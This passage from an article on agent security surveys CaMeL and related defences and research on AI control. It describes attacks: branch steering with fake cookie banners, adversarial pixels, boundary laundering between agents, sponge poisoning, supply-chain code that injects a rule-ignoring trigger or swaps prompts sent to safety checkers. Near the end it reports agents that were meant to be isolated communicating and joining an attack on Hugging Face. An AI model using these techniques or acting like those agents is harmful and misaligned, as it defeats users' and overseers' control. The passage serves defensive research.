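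When a policy can't settle a case, CaMeL asks the user. Willison had warned in 2023 that people who see too many such requests learn to click "OK" without reading them, which would defeat the protection. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if any value involved was untrusted. Sending email or money would require full checks and multi-factor approval. They didn't test this scheme with CaMeL. It may not help much with an assistant whose main job is to send email, since nearly all its useful actions would be in the riskiest group.

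Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If a user tells an agent to do whatever their manager asked for in the latest email, the privileged model can't write the program, because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which Shumailov also co-wrote, calls this a fundamental limitation of CaMeL and of a related design, Fides. The user could read the email and restate the steps as their own request, but then they would be doing much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

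CaMeL limits what an agent does, but it can't ensure that what the agent tells the user is true. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user may then follow it. An attacker could also trick the user into pasting a malicious instruction into the original request, which CaMeL would treat as trusted. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, auditing the agent's answers before the user sees them, and tagging values from uploaded documents so that these can't trigger an irreversible action without special permission.

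The tags fit naturally into CaMeL. The screening and auditing are filters and have the weaknesses that Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had described, but they may still be worth having here. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to catch injections, but in 2023 he made an exception for a model that warns users about copy-and-paste tricks, since an unnecessary warning does little harm.

Information can also leak through side channels, without passing through a forbidden tool call. If a program requests a web page as many times as some secret number, anyone who can see the requests can learn the number by counting them. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals one bit, and differences in running time can reveal more. Tallam and Miller propose limiting loops that depend on secrets, combining repeated requests into one, and making successful and failed steps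 take the same time.

That last repair would further slow CaMeL, which already needs extra calls to a model. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the speeds OpenAI reported for GPT-4. They say they cut the delay by up to half in internal tests, whose details they did not publish, by reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary software where the data has a fixed format.

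They also want a machine-checked proof that secret data can't affect public outputs except through approved channels. A later proposal, *CaMeLoT* (2026), works towards stronger checks by adding temporal logic to CaMeL. Temporal logic is a formal way to state what must always hold or eventually happen as a program runs. It can express rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before payment, and software can check a plan against these rules before the agent starts.

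### Agents that use a screen

In AgentDojo, an agent calls tools with clear names and purposes. A computer-use agent views a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. It normally takes a screenshot after each action to decide what to do next, so an attacker can try to inject instructions at every step. CaMeL would stop the planning model from seeing the screen, but the planner would then have no information about whether a browser is open or where a button is.

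Foerster and colleagues found that a planner could often anticipate these situations. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on screen. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about that description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch. These plans average about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of a typical plan consists of fallbacks that never run.

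On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, so an agent that would otherwise complete 70 tasks out of 100 would complete about 40. Smaller open-source models improved by up to 19 percent. The researchers counted a task as successful if at least one of several attempts worked, so the scores are an upper limit on what a user would get without a way to recognise the successful attempt.

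The agents also remained open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. A plan for browsing the web will probably include a step that closes any cookie banner. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and when the vision model finds it, the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity doesn't help, because the agent has followed its plan. Policies don't help much either. The interpreter can check the recipient of an email, but a click has only a pair of coordinates, which don't show whether it will close a banner or delete a file.

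Foerster and colleagues tried two further checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model to confirm what the first had found. They then designed attacks against both. One also put the fake banner into the page's code. Another altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned a plausible but false answer. The altered advertisement is an adversarial example, the kind of input that had troubled image classifiers a decade earlier. The researchers expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic, so for these agents CaMeL offers a firm guarantee about the plan but only statistical protection for the values used in it.

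### Agents that give instructions to other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap that arises when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, an orchestrator agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, and CaMeL protected each agent separately. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

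The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept it from their planners. But the orchestrator then put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next. Willison had warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another for much the same reason.

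Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Protecting each agent individually still prevents some attacks. It stopped all five attempts at OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack in which planted text makes a database agent open private records.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The orchestrator can still tell the notification agent to send a message to Julie, but the summary travels separately with its tags attached, and the notification agent's planner can't read it. This resembles how programmers dealt with SQL injection. On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the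 last two is tiny, so the case for the new protocol rests mainly on the applicant example, where an attack designed for the boundary worked. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these experiments without any security policies, so the results cover hijacked plans but not forged values.

### The agent as the adversary

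CaMeL's threat model assumes that an outsider deceives an agent that is trying to help its user. In October 2025, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Shumailov discussed a harsher model, which treats the agent itself as a worst-case adversary. The episode, *AI Agents Can Code 10,000 Lines of Hacking Tools In Seconds*, also covered the difference between safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns adversaries.

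The podcast's introduction contrasts agents with the human employees for whom companies designed their existing controls. An agent can run around the clock, reach every part of a company's system at once, and write sophisticated hacking tools in seconds. In Anderson's example of the bank, requiring two people to authorise a large transfer works because two clerks seldom conspire. But a single malicious email may deceive two copies of the same model. A designer can plan for the worst case without believing that agents usually have hostile aims, just as a bank can use such controls without believing that most of its clerks are thieves.

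CaMeL gives only partial protection under this threat model. If the privileged model is the adversary, control-flow integrity helps little, because that model writes the program. But the policies still apply, and as *CaMeLoT* points out, they can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. The remaining protection then depends on how well the policies are written.

Shumailov's company, Sequrity, sold tools for writing and enforcing security rules for agents. *Advanced SQRT Examples* (2026), part of its product documentation, shows how a customer could run an agent as two models and set rules in SQRT, the company's own policy language. In one example, the software tags every internal document as confidential and blocks any email that contains tagged material unless the recipient is at a trusted company. It refuses even when the user directly asks the agent to send a document to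 a Gmail address, so the rule also guards against careless or dishonest employees. In another example, the software refuses a customer's refund request three times and grants it on the fourth, which shows that it will enforce a rule just as reliably when the rule is questionable.

Sequrity gave Shumailov a commercial interest in the argument that safeguards should be placed outside the model. Its home page promised to stop prompt injections "For Good", a much stronger claim than he and his co-authors had made in the CaMeL paper. The company also listed Debenedetti and Hanna Foerster, the first author of the computer-use study, as team members, so people with a stake in the approach produced much of the evidence for it. They also published successful attacks on their own designs, which makes their results easier to trust. An undated copy of the home page carries a notice that Sequrity was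 winding down, although *Can CaMeLs Talk?* still listed it as Shumailov's affiliation in October 2026.

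## How the ideas spread and who disputes them, 2025–2026

Sequrity was one attempt to put Shumailov's ideas into practice, and other researchers and companies have adopted some of them. His influence is easy to overstate, because other security engineers had similar training and sometimes reached the same conclusions on their own. It is clearest in later work on availability, where researchers still use the name "sponge" and cite the paper that introduced it.

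### Later attacks on availability

In their survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues credit Shumailov's group with bringing availability into the study of neural-network security. Their table lists 25 attacks, including the group's original one. Shumailov's group was not alone in thinking of attacks on a network's energy use, since two of the other attacks also date from 2020. One reduced the number of zeros in an image network's activations, and the other made an adaptive network run more of its layers.

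Of the 24 attacks other than sponge examples, 21 target computer vision, even though sponge images had barely worked on ordinary hardware. Many of the later attackers chose vision systems in which the amount of computation depends on the picture. An object detector, for example, proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the duplicates, so an attacker can craft a picture that gives it far more boxes to process. Other networks stop early once their confidence is high enough, and an attacker can keep it low.

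Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack to training. They considered the original too expensive to be practical, because the attacker has to compute new sponges and keep sending them, and a provider can block anyone who repeatedly sends similar inputs. In sponge poisoning the attacker controls part of the training instead, perhaps because the victim has paid an outside company to do it. The attacker chooses the weights w to minimise

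Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w).

The first sum covers all the training data, and the second covers a small part of it. L measures the model's errors, E estimates the energy it uses, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to energy use. The minus sign makes training increase energy use while keeping errors low. The model is still accurate, but more of its neurons are active on every ordinary input, which can cancel almost all the energy savings from chips that skip zeros.

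Poisoning the model weakens the cut-off that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed as a defence, because an operator who measures normal energy use on a poisoned model will set the cut-off too high. Cinà and colleagues also showed that the attacker can keep the increase in energy use below a limit the victim has specified.

In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos extended sponge attacks to spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks send a signal only when enough input has built up, so specialised chips use very little energy when few neurons are signalling. They computed a separate change for each input, which raised the number of energy-consuming operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while the network still gave the same answer at least 98 percent of the time. A single reusable pattern raised the number by only 9 to 24 percent, but they consider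 it the more realistic threat to a battery-powered device because a fixed light in front of a camera might produce it. They estimated the energy from published figures for an Intel chip and did not measure battery drain.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also cites the original paper in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which lists energy-latency attacks among the threats to availability. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, cites the paper under "unbounded consumption", one of the ten risks in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OWASP recommends rate limits and timeouts, which web developers were using long before the paper introduced sponge examples. The attack has become a recognised example of the risk, but the citations aren't evidence that it changed how companies run their models.

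### Signing models and checking their origin

Sponge poisoning requires access to the victim's supply chain, meaning the data, code libraries, pretrained weights and anything else a model depends on that others provide. Shumailov co-wrote two papers on supply chains in 2025.

In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz examined the code libraries. A Python program usually imports packages, which import further packages. A common package for making web requests had 14 dependencies, while Hugging Face's `transformers`, a standard package for running language models, had 305. Python lets any package read and change the variables of the others, so an attacker who gets a few lines of code into one package can reach the model.

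Their example code makes none of the unusual network connections or sensitive system calls that existing scanners look for. One example changes how the software shrinks pictures, which makes a known attack on image classifiers possible again. Another adds a sentence to the text before it reaches the tokeniser, telling the model to ignore its rules if the user mentions a magic word. A filter that checks the user's prompt misses this sentence because the code adds it after the filter has run.

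Gao and colleagues also describe how a malicious package could intercept the messages an application sends to a separate safety-checking service and replace a harmful prompt with a harmless one. This attack complicates Shumailov's wider argument because it defeats a safeguard outside the model. CaMeL's interpreter would have the same weakness if an attacker could change the code it runs on.

To see whether developers were thinking about such attacks, the researchers used language models to search 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects. Only 1.4 percent of those for PyTorch and 1.8 percent for TensorFlow, two frameworks on which many other projects depend, mentioned any supply-chain safeguard. Fifty Linux projects showed a similar pattern. The frequency of these discussions is a rough measure of security, and many had another purpose, such as keeping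 a package at one version so that results stayed reproducible.

In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) examine the risks of downloading models. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or its developer might have trained it on poisoned data, and some attacks of this kind have already happened. In their conference slides, they adapt a standard diagram of eight places where an attacker can interfere with open-source software, replacing the build step with training and the package registry with a model hub. They propose that publishers sign their models and describe cryptographic methods for proving whether a training set included particular data.

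To sign a model, software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, lets developers do this without guarding a permanent key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can spot signatures an insider has made in its name. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list.

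A valid signature shows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, although a developer can attach signed claims about them. If an attacker reordered the training data or planted a backdoor before the developer signed the model, the signature would still be valid.

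Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face, and Google's Kaggle has built a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes.

The paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues can't have prompted NVIDIA's decision, because it came out two months later. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues had also released the signing tool before the paper came out, as described in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). Mihai Maruseac of Google worked on both the tool and the paper, so they are better understood as parts of one effort, in which Shumailov was one of many participants. Later researchers cite the two supply-chain papers. *On the (In)Security of Loading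 Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites the one on signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues before describing an attacker who changes a model's accompanying prompt template but leaves its weights alone.

Signing also has a practical gap, because people who run models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, often made by a third party, that the original developer's signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies and found that none included enough information for someone else to reproduce the file exactly. The person who made the copy could sign it, but that wouldn't prove they had compressed the original faithfully.

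The gap looks fixable. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Even an exact match would not help if the original weights were malicious, because it would show only that they had been compressed faithfully.

### Agent designs that resemble CaMeL

CaMeL won praise from security specialists soon after it appeared. Willison wrote that it broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, said in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that it "seems like an important advance". People often mention his endorsement, but it was a single sentence followed by extracts from a news article.

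One of Schneier's readers replied that people had been building secure systems from untrusted parts for a couple of thousand years. The computing techniques in CaMeL are decades old. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, and Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of secure information flow in 1976. CaMeL's contribution was to show how to apply these techniques around a language model. In a mailing-list post, *Capabilities and prompt injection*, Karp (2025) recalled that Hewlett-Packard had hired Schneier's company in 1999 to review a system that used capabilities, and that the reviewers had judged its security flawed.

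*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six ways to build safer agents, all of which restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. The simplest is an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results. In another, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent email anything to a stranger.

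Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use CaMeL as their example of the pattern in which a model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives. Debenedetti and two other CaMeL authors worked on their paper too, though Shumailov did not, so the same group is partly developing its own idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues chose CaMeL's pattern for only two of their ten example applications, an email and calendar assistant and a booking assistant. A simpler restriction was enough for several of the others.

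Microsoft's design, Fides, is closer to an independent development. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) credit the idea of hiding data in variables to Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which also influenced CaMeL. Fides labels each piece of data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planner in Fides can read tool results during a task. Fides hides a result only if reading it would change the label on everything the planner has seen and so restrict what the planner may do next. A quarantined model can then extract information the planner needs from the hidden result in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

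With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL. When both ran under the same kind of policy enforcement, Fides completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, practical attacks could succeed against every planner the researchers tested, including Fides. As with CaMeL, much of the protection depends on someone writing good policies.

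Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a rule of thumb that needs no special interpreter. Under it, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these powers: reading untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Meta credited a similar rule from the Chromium browser project and Willison's warnings about combining these powers, so Willison is again the common source. The rule is easy to apply, but an email assistant needs all three powers. For such cases Meta relies on human supervision, which has the same problem of tired users as CaMeL.

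Google's Chrome provides the best evidence that CaMeL has influenced a widely used product. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the browser's "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly.

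Chrome's engineers left out a central part of CaMeL, however. Their planning model reads web pages as it works, and the component that vetoes its actions is another model, which can make mistakes. Ordinary software adds some safeguards, such as allowing the model to generate only known public web addresses and asking for confirmation before the agent visits a banking site. Parker describes the system as a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defences meant to make attacks difficult and costly. This aim is weaker than CaMeL's, but a browser agent has to deal with unpredictable pages, which have been a problem for CaMeL too.

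### Training models to resist injection

Chrome's developers also trained Gemini on known attacks. Developers who favour this approach can point out that a model that usually ignores injected instructions is safer in every application, including those without a written policy. Such a model can also handle open-ended tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers ran automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini, adapted the attacks to each defence, and used successful ones to train the model. The training made Gemini more resistant but not immune, and the researchers recommended combining it with other safeguards. Shumailov co-wrote the paper, so he has worked on hardening models himself, but he objects to making a system's security depend on that hardening.

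He also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The papers introducing these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers concluded that a fixed set of attacks is not an adequate test of a defence. But all 12 defences relied on prompting, training, or detecting attacks, so the study doesn't compare these methods with designs like CaMeL.

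Developers have since begun to report how much more often attacks succeed when an attacker can try again. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a single strong injection attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 about one time in 20, and that at least one of ten attempts worked about a third of the time. That model is a year old, and its figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. The difference between one attempt and ten still matters, for the same reason as with filters, especially for an agent that pays invoices rather than one that summarises news.

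### Safety, security and good aims

Other critics think security engineering addresses only part of the problem. Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff argued in 2025 that people often confuse AI safety with AI security. Much like Shumailov, they distinguish the two by whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. Safety and security can affect each other, since a break-in may cause an accident, but a secure system can still be unsafe. For example, a medical assistant may recommend the wrong dose even if no attacker can compromise it.

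The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many safety problems security methods can address. They can address some. A rule that stops an agent from deleting files works equally well whether the cause is a hacker or a misunderstanding, but, like CaMeL's policies, it doesn't prevent wrong advice.

Some alignment researchers had already concluded, as Shumailov did, that a developer shouldn't have to trust the model. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, proposed an approach they called AI control. They assumed that a model might secretly be trying to cause harm and designed ways to get useful work from it anyway, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check its code. They came to this view because they feared that training might produce a deceptive model, whereas Shumailov came to it through attacking models from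 outside.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to this programme in a 2025 LessWrong post, *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He thought the greater danger was that people would ask early AI systems how to make far more powerful ones safe, receive answers that looked convincing but were wrong, and act on them. Restricting the early systems' actions would not prevent this. Wentworth was criticising AI control, but his argument applies at least as well to CaMeL, which doesn't check whether an agent's answers are true. On this view, a safe future depends on models having good aims and people being able to tell whether they do, and limits on actions can at best give people more time.

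Supporters of limits can accept all of that and still want limits, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI has good aims. In August 2026 the evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that many had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Developers who rely mainly on training have to explain why it didn't stop the agents from taking part. But the isolation, a system-level defence, also failed, so anyone who relies on such barriers has to show that they will hold when capable agents look for ways around them.
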